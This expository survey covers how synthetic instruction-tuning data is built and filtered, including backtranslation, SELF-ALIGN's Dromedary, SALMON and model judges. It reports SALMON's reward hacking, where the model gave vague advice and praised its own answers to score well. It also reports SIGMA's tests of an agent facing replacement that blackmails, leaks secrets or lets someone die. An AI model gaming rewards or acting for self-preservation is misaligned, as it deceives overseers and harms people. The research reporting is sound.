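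LongForm did well without rating its pairs, whereas Li and colleagues found unrated pairs useless. LongForm's instruction writer was stronger, and its web pages were more carefully chosen. The tests also measured different things. METEOR gives higher scores to text that resembles human writing, while GPT-4 judged how well a response served the user.

### Rewriting the answers too

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a step to Humpback's method. After the backward model wrote an instruction and the forward model rated the pair, Llama 2 70B Chat rewrote the web text as a better response. The paper also used Dolma, a free collection of web text, instead of ClueWeb, which requires paid access.

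Trained on 51,200 examples, Llama 2 70B had a win rate of 87.4% with unchanged web text and 91.7% with rewritten text. Rewriting helped more than rating did, since rewritten text from unrated pairs reached 90.5%. However, the rewriter was a tuned chat model, so rewriting introduced distillation into the data.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested whether the web text still contributed anything. They gave Llama 2 70B Chat the same 25,600 instructions twice, once with the web text to rewrite and once without it. Training on the rewritten responses gave a win rate of 90.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 87.6% for the responses written from scratch, a difference of about 21 of the 805 prompts. The wording of the rewritten responses was also more varied than in those written from scratch, though less varied than in the original pages.

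Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100,000 examples from each of several methods, all using Llama 3 70B Instruct as the generator. The methods that needed web text drew on the same pages:

| Method | Source of the response | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate (%) | IFEval, % |
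|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction backtranslation | Web text, unchanged | 5.2 | 26.9 |
| DoG-Instruct | Web text, reworked by a model | 11.8 | 36.6 |
| Magpie | The model alone | 23.6 | 33.8 |
| WebR, the paper's own method | The model, working from web text | 25.3 | 41.4 |

Unchanged human text did by far the worst. Judges' preference for an assistant's style can't fully explain this, because a program scores IFEval. The base model's pretraining had already included many web pages, so training it to reproduce more of them probably taught it little about how an assistant responds. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to backtranslation, because Jiang and colleagues applied the method to ordinary web pages, maths pages and code, whereas Li and colleagues had used popular, well-linked sites.

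For a third of WebR's examples, the model guesses an instruction for a web text, answers it, and then revises the answer using the text. In a version that used GPT-4o mini, skipping the revision lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.2% to 31.6% but raised the IFEval score from 43.6% to 44.7%. Human-written answers therefore kept a small advantage after rewriting in both studies, though not on every test in the second. The advantage probably comes from the answers' content, since a model replaced most of their wording.

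### Recent uses of human text

Some newer projects use human text mainly as a source of questions. In *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 2.8 million questions based on web documents and then answer them. For 82% of the questions, the model could extract a reference answer from the document. In one test, discarding responses that disagreed with the reference answer left 7,646 of 12,349 examples and improved the trained model by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

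Other projects still train on the human text itself. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models, lists backtranslation from high-quality text among its sources of instruction data. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to reasoning traces, the written steps that a model produces before its final answer. GPT-4o invented requests for classic books from their opening paragraphs, and other examples came from stories that people had posted online and from existing instruction datasets. A model then drafted a plan for each text and revised it piece by piece, keeping the changes that made the finished text easier to predict. With $x$ as the request, $y$ as the text and $z$ as the reasoning, the search looks for

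$$z^* = \arg\min_z \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, z).$$

PPL stands for perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. If a better plan lowers that loss from 2.3 to 2.0, for example, perplexity falls from about 10 to 7.4. The researchers can use perplexity to score reasoning about a story, where there is no correct answer to check. A low score means that the plan helps to predict the text, though the original writer may have planned it differently.

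The largest of these projects, *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026), applies the idea to pretraining. It turned about 18 million real user queries into templates with blanks, matched the templates to web documents and produced over a billion instruction-answer pairs. At least 80% of each answer comes word for word from the document. To save computing time, the model writes only the first and last few words of each copied passage, and a program fills in the rest.

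Models with 1.8 billion parameters, pretrained only on these pairs, answered 33.0% of questions correctly on MixEval, a mixture of academic tests. Models given ordinary pretraining on the same collection of documents scored 24.0%, and those pretrained on documents that a model had rephrased scored 22.8%. This is a better result for human wording than Jiang and colleagues found. But the rephrased documents weren't paired with users' questions, so the gain may come more from the questions than from who wrote the answers.

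## Can a short list of principles replace example answers?

SELF-ALIGN relies mostly on written rules, whereas Self-Instruct began with solved examples and instruction backtranslation needs human-written pages. Sun, Shen and colleagues described the method in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (May 2023). They gave 16 principles and five worked examples to a base model, LLaMA 65B, and had it answer its own questions with all of these in the prompt. They then trained it to answer without the principles or examples, and called the resulting assistant Dromedary.

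### The four stages

In the first stage, LLaMA wrote 267,597 questions by the Self-Instruct method. The researchers also wanted questions that a language model can't answer or tends to get wrong, so they wrote 20 more seed questions, each of a different type, such as those that require legal expertise or knowledge of future events. LLaMA proposed new topics for each type and then wrote another 99,121 questions about them.

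In the second stage, LLaMA answers each question after reading the principles and the worked examples. The principles include discouraging illegal or harmful activity, admitting gaps in knowledge, asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous and presenting both sides of controversial topics. Each worked example contains "internal thoughts", a few sentences identifying the type of question and the numbered principles that apply. LLaMA follows this pattern and writes its own thoughts before each answer.

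The third stage is called principle engraving. The researchers dropped low-quality responses, which left 258,878, and deleted the principles, worked examples and thoughts. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on the remaining questions and answers.

The engraved model's answers were often too brief, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage without answering the question. In the fourth stage, verbose cloning, the researchers therefore prompted it to write long, detailed responses. They trained the original LLaMA on 358,777 of these to make the final Dromedary.

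An invented query, modelled on the paper's worked example about the weather, would pass through the stages like this:

1. For the type "questions that require real-time information", LLaMA proposes the topic "Lisbon airport" and writes "Are flights from Lisbon delayed today?"
2. LLaMA's thoughts note that the question needs current information, and cite the principles on being helpful, admitting ignorance and having no real-time data. Its answer is that it can't see live flight data, and it suggests checking the airline's website.
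3. The training example keeps only the question and this answer. After training, the model should respond in a similar way to a question about today's trains, with no principles in its prompt.
4. Prompted for more detail, the engraved model answers again, perhaps explaining how to look up a flight number. Dromedary learns from this longer version.

### Why the prompt becomes unnecessary

The third and fourth stages both use context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the technique at Anthropic, using a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. The loss is

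$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is the text that follows it and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. This is the same divergence as in distillation from a stronger teacher, except that the teacher is the original model with a prompt. Because $C$ never changes, the prompted model's answers vary only with the question, so a model that sees only the question can in principle learn to give the same answers.

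Fine-tuning a model on a text has a different effect from putting that text in its prompt. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 straight away but does follow the counting pattern once a list begins. Similarly, fine-tuning LLaMA on the text of the 16 principles would mostly make it more likely to write lists of principles.

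SELF-ALIGN approximates the loss by sampling one answer per question, and it also leaves out the thoughts. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the thoughts and $y$ the answer, the student's target before any filtering is

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_0(z \mid x, C)\, p_0(y \mid x, z, C).$$

The student therefore has to give the answer directly, although its teacher wrote notes before reaching it. This should be easy when the notes only classify the question, and harder when they contain actual reasoning steps. Even so, *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) found that context distillation could train a model to do tasks such as adding eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps.

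Removing the prompt also saves space. The principles and examples took up about 1,800 tokens, and the researchers allowed only 256 for the thoughts and answer together, which may be one reason the answers were so brief. When they later moved to Llama 2, which handles longer prompts, and revised the worked examples, they no longer needed the fourth stage.

Sun and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one on alignment benchmarks. This is surprising, since *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) describes the prompted model as the theoretical upper limit of context distillation. In the original experiments at Anthropic, Askell and colleagues found that human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

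The results are compatible, because the limit applies to a student that copies everything its teacher writes, and SELF-ALIGN discarded some of the answers before training. Suppose the prompted model follows the right principles in 80% of its answers, and the filter removes half of the failures and none of the successes. About 89% of the training answers are then good, and a student that matches them will beat its teacher. Sun and colleagues instead attribute the student's advantage to generalisation from training directly on good answers, which could also have contributed.

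### How well Dromedary did

The first test below is TruthfulQA, in which models answer questions that invite common misconceptions, and other models grade the answers. In the second, from Askell and colleagues, a model chooses the better response in each of about 200 pairs, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities.

| Model | TruthfulQA: truthful, % | TruthfulQA: truthful and informative, % | Choosing the better response: all pairs, % | Choosing the better response: harmlessness, % |
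|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 57 | 53 | 77 | 71 |
| Alpaca 65B (rebuilt) | 47 | 47 | 79 | 76 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 59 | not reported | not reported |
| Vicuna 13B | 84 | 84 | not reported | not reported |
| ChatGPT | not reported | not reported | 87 | 95 |
| Dromedary before lengthening | 74 | 57 | 85 | 91 |
| Dromedary, final | 72 | 61 | 83 | 91 |

The final Dromedary gave truthful answers 15 percentage points more often than LLaMA, but answers that were both truthful and informative only 8 points more often. Nearly half of the gain in truthfulness therefore came from answers that avoided falsehoods by saying little, as one might expect from a model taught to admit ignorance. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, did much better than Dromedary on both measures with a fifth as many parameters.

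Sun and colleagues also report that Dromedary reached a record 69% accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, higher than GPT-4. But the two figures may not be comparable, because Sun and colleagues modified the ranking method to ask Dromedary whether each option was true or false, and they took GPT-4's result from OpenAI.

Almost all of the improvement on the paired responses was in harmlessness, which rose 20 points, or about ten pairs. Honesty rose from 72% to 74%, or about one pair. The test measures whether a model can recognise a better response, which is easier than writing one.

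For the chat comparison, GPT-4 rated answers to 80 questions it had also written. Dromedary beat text-davinci-003 and Alpaca but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. It did better than Vicuna on maths, coding and estimation, where its larger base model probably helped, and worse on general knowledge, role-play and writing. The researchers added two example conversations to Dromedary's prompt to improve its answers. The test comes from LMSYS's *Vicuna* announcement, which calls the approach "not yet a rigorous" one.

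Lengthening the answers raised the share that were both truthful and informative from 57% to 61% and improved Dromedary's ratings in the chat comparison, though some of that second gain may come from GPT-4's tendency to rate longer answers higher. On the paired responses, accuracy fell from 85% to 83%, mostly because of a drop from 88% to 81% in the "other" category. The overall loss is only about four pairs, which could easily be chance. Sun and colleagues saw similar losses on other multiple-choice tests and call them a "verbose tax", but they don't know the cause.

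### What the 300 lines contain

Sun and colleagues say that the whole process needed fewer than 300 lines of human annotation, made up of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. That count leaves out 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, that helped Dromedary identify itself correctly. There are about four times as many of these pairs as there are items in the count. The count also leaves out the prompt for longer answers and the two conversations added for the chat test. None of the omitted material is likely to explain the gain in harmlessness.

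The lines also draw on a good deal of other people's experience, including the principles behind Anthropic's Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and published research into which prompts improve a model's answers. The worked examples seem to imitate ChatGPT. One begins "As an AI language model", gives September 2021 as the assistant's knowledge cutoff, as ChatGPT did at the time, and then offers a numbered list of what it can say. Dromedary copied this layout in its answers to quite different questions, such as how to get into someone else's online accounts.

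The contribution of the principles themselves is less clear. Sun and colleagues left testing the effect of adding and removing principles to future work, so the five examples may account for most of the result. Even the examples didn't always work. In one, a user asks who Zhiqing Sun is (he is the paper's first author), and the assistant replies that it lacks the information and asks for more context. When the researchers asked the trained Dromedary the same question, it made up a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, born in 1966.

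Meta released LLaMA less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, so LLaMA can't have learned much about being an assistant from ChatGPT's output. But web text has long included help forums, customer-service chats and stories about polite robots. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Askell and colleagues found that base models given their 14 conversations often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the conversations showed an assistant refusing anything. The models must have learned that behaviour in pretraining. SELF-ALIGN's short prompt probably worked similarly, by selecting and shaping a character that LLaMA could already imitate. The researchers had to write only 300 lines, but the result also depended on the human writing in LLaMA's pretraining data.

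### Principles as a scoring guide

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, also uses written principles, but applies them after the model has answered. The model criticises its answer against a principle and then revises it, so the full list never has to fit into one prompt. Unlike SELF-ALIGN, Constitutional AI starts from a model already trained with RLHF.

In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) added a reinforcement learning stage to SELF-ALIGN and produced Dromedary-2 from Llama 2 70B. A reward model normally gives a response the same score even if the developers' goals change. SALMON's reward model takes a list of principles as input along with the response, so developers can change what it rewards by editing the list.

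To create training data for the reward model, the fine-tuned model compares two responses under each principle separately. The strength of its preference is the difference between the log probabilities of choosing each response, averaged over both orders of presentation. A program then picks several principles at random, reverses some of them, and labels the pair according to whichever principle gives the strongest preference. If response A wins on conciseness by 0.5 and response B wins on ethics by 2, B is labeled the preferred response. If the program had reversed the ethics principle, A would be preferred instead. The reward model therefore has to use the principles to predict the label.

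During training, the model found ways to score well without being more helpful. It gave vague advice instead of solutions, praised its own answers, and added unnecessary lessons after solving maths problems. The researchers wrote a new principle against each habit and reused the same reward model, whereas ordinary RLHF would have required collecting new human preference data.

On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, Dromedary-2 scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning and 7.37 after it. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, trained on over a million human preferences, scored 6.88. Even without reinforcement learning, then, training on answers written under principles may match Meta's much more expensive training, at least by GPT-4's scoring. However, Dromedary-2 was weaker than Llama 2 Chat on the second turn until it went through reinforcement learning, perhaps because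 it had trained only on opening questions.

SALMON needed little new human work to train Dromedary-2, but it used a lot of existing human work. The paper lists six human demonstrations and no human preference annotations for the model. However, the reward model was first trained on 160,000 human preferences that Anthropic had published, plus 160,000 from another public dataset. The researchers also no longer generated the questions, and instead took 150,000 from existing collections, including 90,000 from ShareGPT.

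### Later methods

By 2026, the principles had grown into long documents, and the models using them had usually been through assistant training already. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) started with Qwen3.6 27B, a tuned model that can reason before answering, and gave it an eight-section description of good behaviour, adapted partly from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The model wrote difficult dilemmas and a scoring guide for each, then answered every dilemma 16 times with the description in its prompt. For each dilemma, *SIGMA* kept the best answer that the model judged fully consistent with the description, then trained the model on these answers with the description removed. Unlike SELF-ALIGN, *SIGMA* kept the reasoning in the training data.

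They tested the result on simulated office scenarios in which an AI agent that is about to be replaced can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die. The share of runs with such behaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. A simpler version, closer to SELF-ALIGN, reached 11.6% with plainer questions and one unfiltered answer to each. Most of the improvement therefore came from the basic step of answering with the principles and training without them.

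When Zhang and colleagues switched off the trained model's reasoning during the test, the rate rose to 38.4%. This suggests that deleting the thoughts, as SELF-ALIGN did, might lose much of the benefit in situations that differ from the training questions, though Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model that way. They also varied the description, and found that keeping only the titles of the principles reduced misconduct less than the full explanations. Keeping only the safety principles reduced it most, but on a separate test the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8.

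These results are only indirect evidence about base models, because Qwen's earlier training may have taught it much of the behaviour in the description. The model might also have recognised the scenarios as tests, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

If a developer trains principles into a model, changing one means generating new answers and training again. *Reflect* (2026) avoids this by having the model criticise and revise each answer against the principles at the time of use. The revised answers can still serve as training data. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains the model to revise answers this way, pairing each training prompt with a randomly chosen set of principles. A developer can then supply a new set in the prompt without retraining.

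## How much do the seeds and the filters matter?

In the few experiments that vary them, the seeds' format and subject seem to matter more than their number. Researchers have studied filters more closely. Several groups found that training on a small part of a model-written dataset worked better than training on all of it, but they chose very different parts.

### The designs compared

A filter can test an example's novelty, form, difficulty or quality. The table below adds three projects to the methods already described. For *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to filter Alpaca's data. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had a model analyse two seed instructions and plan a new one before writing it. *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes 5 million Python programming tasks made at Nvidia.

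| Method | Seeds | What the filter tests | Who applies it | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks written for the project | Novelty, form | A program | – |
| Unnatural Instructions | 15 examples from SuperNI | Form, exact repeats | A program | – |
| AlpaGasus | Self-Instruct's 175, through Alpaca | Quality | ChatGPT | 18% |
| Evol-Instruct | Alpaca's 52,000 instructions | Change from the original, form | ChatGPT and a program | About 95% |
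| Humpback | 3,200 pairs from Open Assistant | Quality | A model trained on the seeds, then its successor | 8% |
| Dromedary | 195 prompts, 16 principles, 5 worked examples | Quality | The researchers | About 71% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct (chat) | About 4,000 real users' requests | Quality | A reward model | 3% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 1.43 million coding tasks and 25,443 competition problems | Form, overlap with test questions | A program | About 56% |
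| Agentic Self-Instruct (computer science) | Over 10,000 research papers | Difficulty, then quality | Two solvers and a judge, then a final check | About one question per eight papers |

The share of data kept depends on where the researchers set their cutoffs, so a low share doesn't mean that most of the data was bad. For chat requests, Yu and colleagues generated 32 instructions from each pair of seeds and kept only the one with the highest reward model score. They did this because scores differed by topic, so a single cutoff for the whole dataset changed the mix of topics.

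### What the seeds fix

Few experiments change only the seeds, so evidence of their effect is limited. The clearest result is about format and comes from Honovich and colleagues, who generated 2,000 examples from each of their five groups of three seeds and trained a T5 model on each set. Four of the models scored between 46.0 and 46.9 on SuperNI's validation tasks, but the fifth scored 41.9.

In the weak group, only one of the three seeds included constraints on the answer, such as a list of allowed labels. The generator followed this pattern and left 1,376 of its 2,000 examples without constraints, compared with 28 to 880 for the other groups. When the researchers removed the constraints field from the whole procedure, the score fell from 46.9 to 41.7. A small difference in the seeds' format could therefore explain most of the weak group's result.

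Mixing data from all five groups gave a score of 46.1, no better than the scores for most single groups. Wang and colleagues had expected more diverse seeds to produce more diverse and better tasks. However, all 15 seeds came from the benchmark used for the test, so the experiment can't show what seeds from elsewhere would have added.

The seeds seem to limit topics less strictly than format. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that these methods often inherit limited variety from their seeds. But when Honovich and colleagues sorted 200 of their examples by hand, they found 117 different kinds of task.

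The starting topics can still affect what the student learns, as WizardLM's lower maths score with ShareGPT prompts suggests. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* describes choosing seeds that cover rare topics or are difficult. One rule selects instructions whose topic label occurs fewer than 200 times, and another selects the 50,000 instructions on which fine-tuning reduced the model's loss least.

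Ahmad and colleagues tested whether using more seeds improves results. They generated 2.5 million coding tasks from a small set of LeetCode problems and another 2.5 million from the 25,443 competition problems. The larger seed set raised a Llama model's HumanEval score from 69.5% to 71.3% and a Qwen model's from 81.7% to 84.8%, which is three and five more problems out of 164. Scores on MBPP, another coding test, barely changed. Using the 1.43 million general coding tasks as seeds gave similar results to using the competition problems, although there were 56 times as many general tasks.

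Researchers have studied tone less. Dromedary tends to answer in the layout of its worked examples, which suggests that the examples can set the tone, but this is an observation about one model, not a controlled test.

### Keeping the best-rated answers

For AlpaGasus, ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 responses from 0 to 5. Chen and colleagues kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA models on them with Alpaca's original settings. On 730 prompts from four sets, GPT-4 rated these models above models trained on the full data. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and by majority vote AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64.

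AlpaGasus also beat a model trained on 9,000 examples chosen at random, so the selection itself helped. Lowering the cutoff to 4.0 kept 39,000 examples and gave a model about as good as the original Alpaca. Training on only 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples gave worse results than using all of them.

The benefit was much smaller on tests with fixed answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score rose from 11.7% to 12.2%, a gain of less than one problem. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 40.9% to 38.8%. The random sample gave 36.9%, so careful selection avoided only about half of the loss from discarding data.

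The filter also kept disproportionately few coding examples, 85 of 718, compared with about 127 at the average rate. AlpaGasus had no advantage over Alpaca on coding prompts.

ChatGPT's ratings reflected more than accuracy. ChatGPT gave a reasonable comparison of commercial and investment banks only 4.0, partly because the answer could have included more detail. It gave 2.0 to the answer "Animal: No, it's a vegetable" for a banana, saying that the answer had called the banana an animal. When Chen and colleagues applied the filter to GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions, it kept only about a quarter of them, and many of the rejected answers were probably acceptable.

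### Keeping the longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used a much simpler rule and kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. ChatGPT had given most of these a rating of 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have excluded them. They compared several training sets using Llama 2 7B:

| Training data | MT-Bench, out of 10 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Average response length on AlpacaEval 2 (characters) |
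|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 3.74 | 2.74 | 586 |
| 1,000 shortest | 1.78 | – | – |
| 1,000 at random | 3.74 | – | – |
| 1,000 rated highest by ChatGPT | 3.63 | 2.69 | 745 |
| LIMA, 1,000 curated examples | 3.95 | 2.74 | 1,360 |
| 1,000 longest | 3.96 | 3.16 | 1,810 |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten by ChatGPT | 4.18 | 6.00 | 1,732 |

In direct comparisons on 1,030 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest responses to the models trained on all of Alpaca, on the highest-rated examples, and on LIMA. The longest-response model beat the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%. Its 0.42-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 is much less impressive, since that is only three or four of the 805 prompts.

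Choosing examples by length also helped less on a different dataset. On Alpaca, a model trained on the longest examples beat one trained on a random 1,000 in 72.1% of comparisons and lost 9.9%, with PaLM 2 as the judge. On Evol-Instruct's data, the figures were 39.7% and 31.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that selection helps less there because the data is better to begin with.

### Keeping the most useful worked examples

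In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) tested whether an example that helps a model when placed in its prompt is also good training data. For each candidate example, they found related instructions, sorted them into groups and used the most complex one from each group as a test. They then measured how much the candidate helped the model predict the responses to these test instructions.

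Their measure starts with instruction-following difficulty, the perplexity of a response $y$ after its instruction $x$, divided by its perplexity without the instruction:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}.$$

Suppose a response has a perplexity of 8 on its own and 6 when it follows its instruction, so its difficulty is 0.75. If adding the candidate to the prompt lowers the perplexity to 4.8, the difficulty becomes 0.6, and the candidate's influence is 0.15. The score gives more weight to influence on less similar instructions, to favour examples whose benefits carry over. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring candidates, skipping any that were too similar to one already chosen.

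In one paper, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the 10% selected as best from each of two datasets, Alpaca's instructions with GPT-4's answers and a filtered WizardLM set. A GPT judge preferred all four models to those trained on the full datasets. On benchmarks, the selected data gave a higher score in 35 of 44 comparisons. Mistral's school maths score rose from 18.7% to 28.5% with the selected Alpaca data but fell from 32.4% to 29.4% with the selected WizardLM data. Two of the 44 comparisons are doubtful because the paper lists identical AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama and Mistral trained on all the Alpaca data.

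Hard examples weren't necessarily useful. The hardest 10% and the most influential 10% (before weighting) overlapped by 10% in the Alpaca data and 14% in WizardLM, and chance alone would give 10%. The paper's abstract describes the relationship as negative, but the reported correlations across the full datasets are positive, at 0.39 and 0.26.

### Why might less data work better?

The discarded examples might do harm or be redundant, or judges might prefer models trained on longer answers. Telling these explanations apart requires different controls.

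Training on a random sample the same size as the filtered set tests whether the full dataset is redundant. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a random 1,000 Alpaca examples matched the full 52,000 on MT-Bench, so much of the dataset may be redundant for that test. But redundancy can't explain why AlpaGasus beat a random sample of the same size. Han and Huang's main experiments have no random control. The four rival selection methods they tested also beat the full data in judged comparisons, so a random tenth of the data might have too.

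They did include a random sample in a medical experiment, where each subset had 30% of the data. Models trained on their selection beat those trained on the random sample on all six scores, but beat those trained on the full data on only three. With Llama, training on the random sample gave far lower scores than training on the full data on all three tests, so evidently much of this dataset was not redundant.

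To test whether bad examples do harm, researchers can train on them without changing the amount of data. Ahmad and colleagues trained a Qwen model on four sets of 500,000 coding examples:

| Examples selected | HumanEval, % | MBPP, % |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.9 | 81.0 |
| Solution failed every test | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Solution passed every test | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| Solution got the top rating from a model | 84.8 | 82.3 |

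Programs score both benchmarks, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't affect the results. Training only on solutions that failed their tests lowered the HumanEval score by only 2.9 points, or about five problems. But a model also wrote the tests, and some were wrong, so the failed set probably contained many correct solutions.

The best control for length is to compare answers of similar length. When Zhao and colleagues prompted a Mistral model trained on all of Alpaca to write more, its answers averaged 197 tokens. Judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples, whose answers averaged 184. Human raters, who were told to ignore length, preferred a Llama model trained on the longest examples to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgements. ChatGPT's rewriting nearly doubled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate while making the answers slightly shorter. Length therefore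 isn't the whole explanation, though raters may not be able to ignore it completely.

Training settings can also change which dataset performs better. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) compared LIMA with the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples under 16 combinations of settings. LIMA consistently did better under some combinations, and the Alpaca examples did under others. The Alpaca examples were arguably ahead at the best settings, which used 15 passes over the data, whereas many studies of 1,000-example sets use only three. Differences in settings are also a problem for comparisons between small and full datasets. Zhao and colleagues used 15 passes for LIMA and their selected sets of 1,000 examples but only three for the full Alpaca dataset.

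### Errors that a model can't filter out

A model can catch some of its own mistakes, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it, but it can't reliably remove the ones it doesn't recognise. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and the model can recognise half of these errors. Even if it removes all 20 and keeps every correct answer, 20 of the remaining 80 are wrong. The error rate has fallen from 40% to 25%, but the model accepts every remaining error as correct. If these errors are also more consistent than the ones it caught, training may reinforce them more strongly.

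Taking a vote among several answers has the same weakness. For reasoning tasks, Yu and colleagues had a model write a question and an answer together. A model then answered the question several more times, and the researchers kept the example only if the most common answer matched the original. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. With enough attempts, the wrong answer will win almost every vote, so the filter will keep the wrong answers and discard the right ones. Writing the question may help the model get the original answer right, but the filter will still reject that answer if it loses the vote.

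OpenCodeInstruct contains some evidence of this problem. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, wrote the solutions, wrote ten tests for each and rated the solutions out of 5. In the experiment above, solutions that failed every test had an average rating of 4.22, compared with 4.53 for those that passed every test. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the generally high ratings to the model's bias towards its own answers. Running the code adds an outside check, but a failure shows only that the solution and the test are inconsistent. If the model makes the same mistake about the task in both, a wrong solution will pass.

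The model's ratings still produced the best of the four training sets, so self-filtering can be useful. Catching the remaining errors takes information the model doesn't have, such as human-written tests, a reliable source document or a stronger model's judgement. For instance, GPT-4 identified good training pairs far more reliably than Humpback's own raters did.

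## Can a chat model be fairly judged by the model that taught it?

A model that rates its own training data can miss the errors it also makes. A similar problem arises after training if the judge model wrote the student's training answers or is closely related to the model that did. In an early example, LMSYS announced in March 2023 that Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The judge was GPT-4, which comes from the same company as ChatGPT. GPT-4 had also written the 80 test questions, which were later used to test Dromedary. For each question, it read both models' answers together and scored each out of 10. Vicuna received 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote.

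That percentage is hard to interpret. By the same arithmetic, the untuned LLaMA 13B had 74% of Vicuna's quality, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's total score also depended on the other model in the prompt. It was 638 when paired with ChatGPT and 704 when paired with Alpaca, and that 66-point difference is larger than the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

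### From 80 questions to standard benchmarks

The Vicuna researchers later studied judge models more rigorously in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 human-written questions, each with a follow-up. On this test, GPT-4 gave Vicuna 13B an average of 6.39 out of 10 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, 7.94. Vicuna's score was 80% of ChatGPT's, down from 92% in the earlier evaluation.

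To check GPT-4's verdicts, the researchers collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When ties are included and the inconsistent verdicts are counted as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans, compared with 33% for random guessing.

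Agreement also depended on the gap between the two models, ranging from about 70% when they were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better. Judges are therefore least reliable in the comparisons researchers often care about most, such as those between two versions of a model trained on slightly different data.

GPT-4 had other weaknesses as a judge. When it compared two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, it gave the same verdict whichever came first only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials, including some problems it could solve itself. Showing it a reference answer reduced this to 3 of 20.

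Zheng and colleagues also found that a judge's score can level off even when more training data still improves a model's knowledge. Training LLaMA 7B on about 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, and training it on the full set, which had almost 80 times as much text, raised the score only to 6.00. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, the small set raised the score from 35.2% to 37.3%, and the full set raised it to 47.1%.

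The same study introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. Its rankings became the usual standard for checking automatic benchmarks, although an answer's appearance can also sway voters.

### Correcting for length

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text is useless. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

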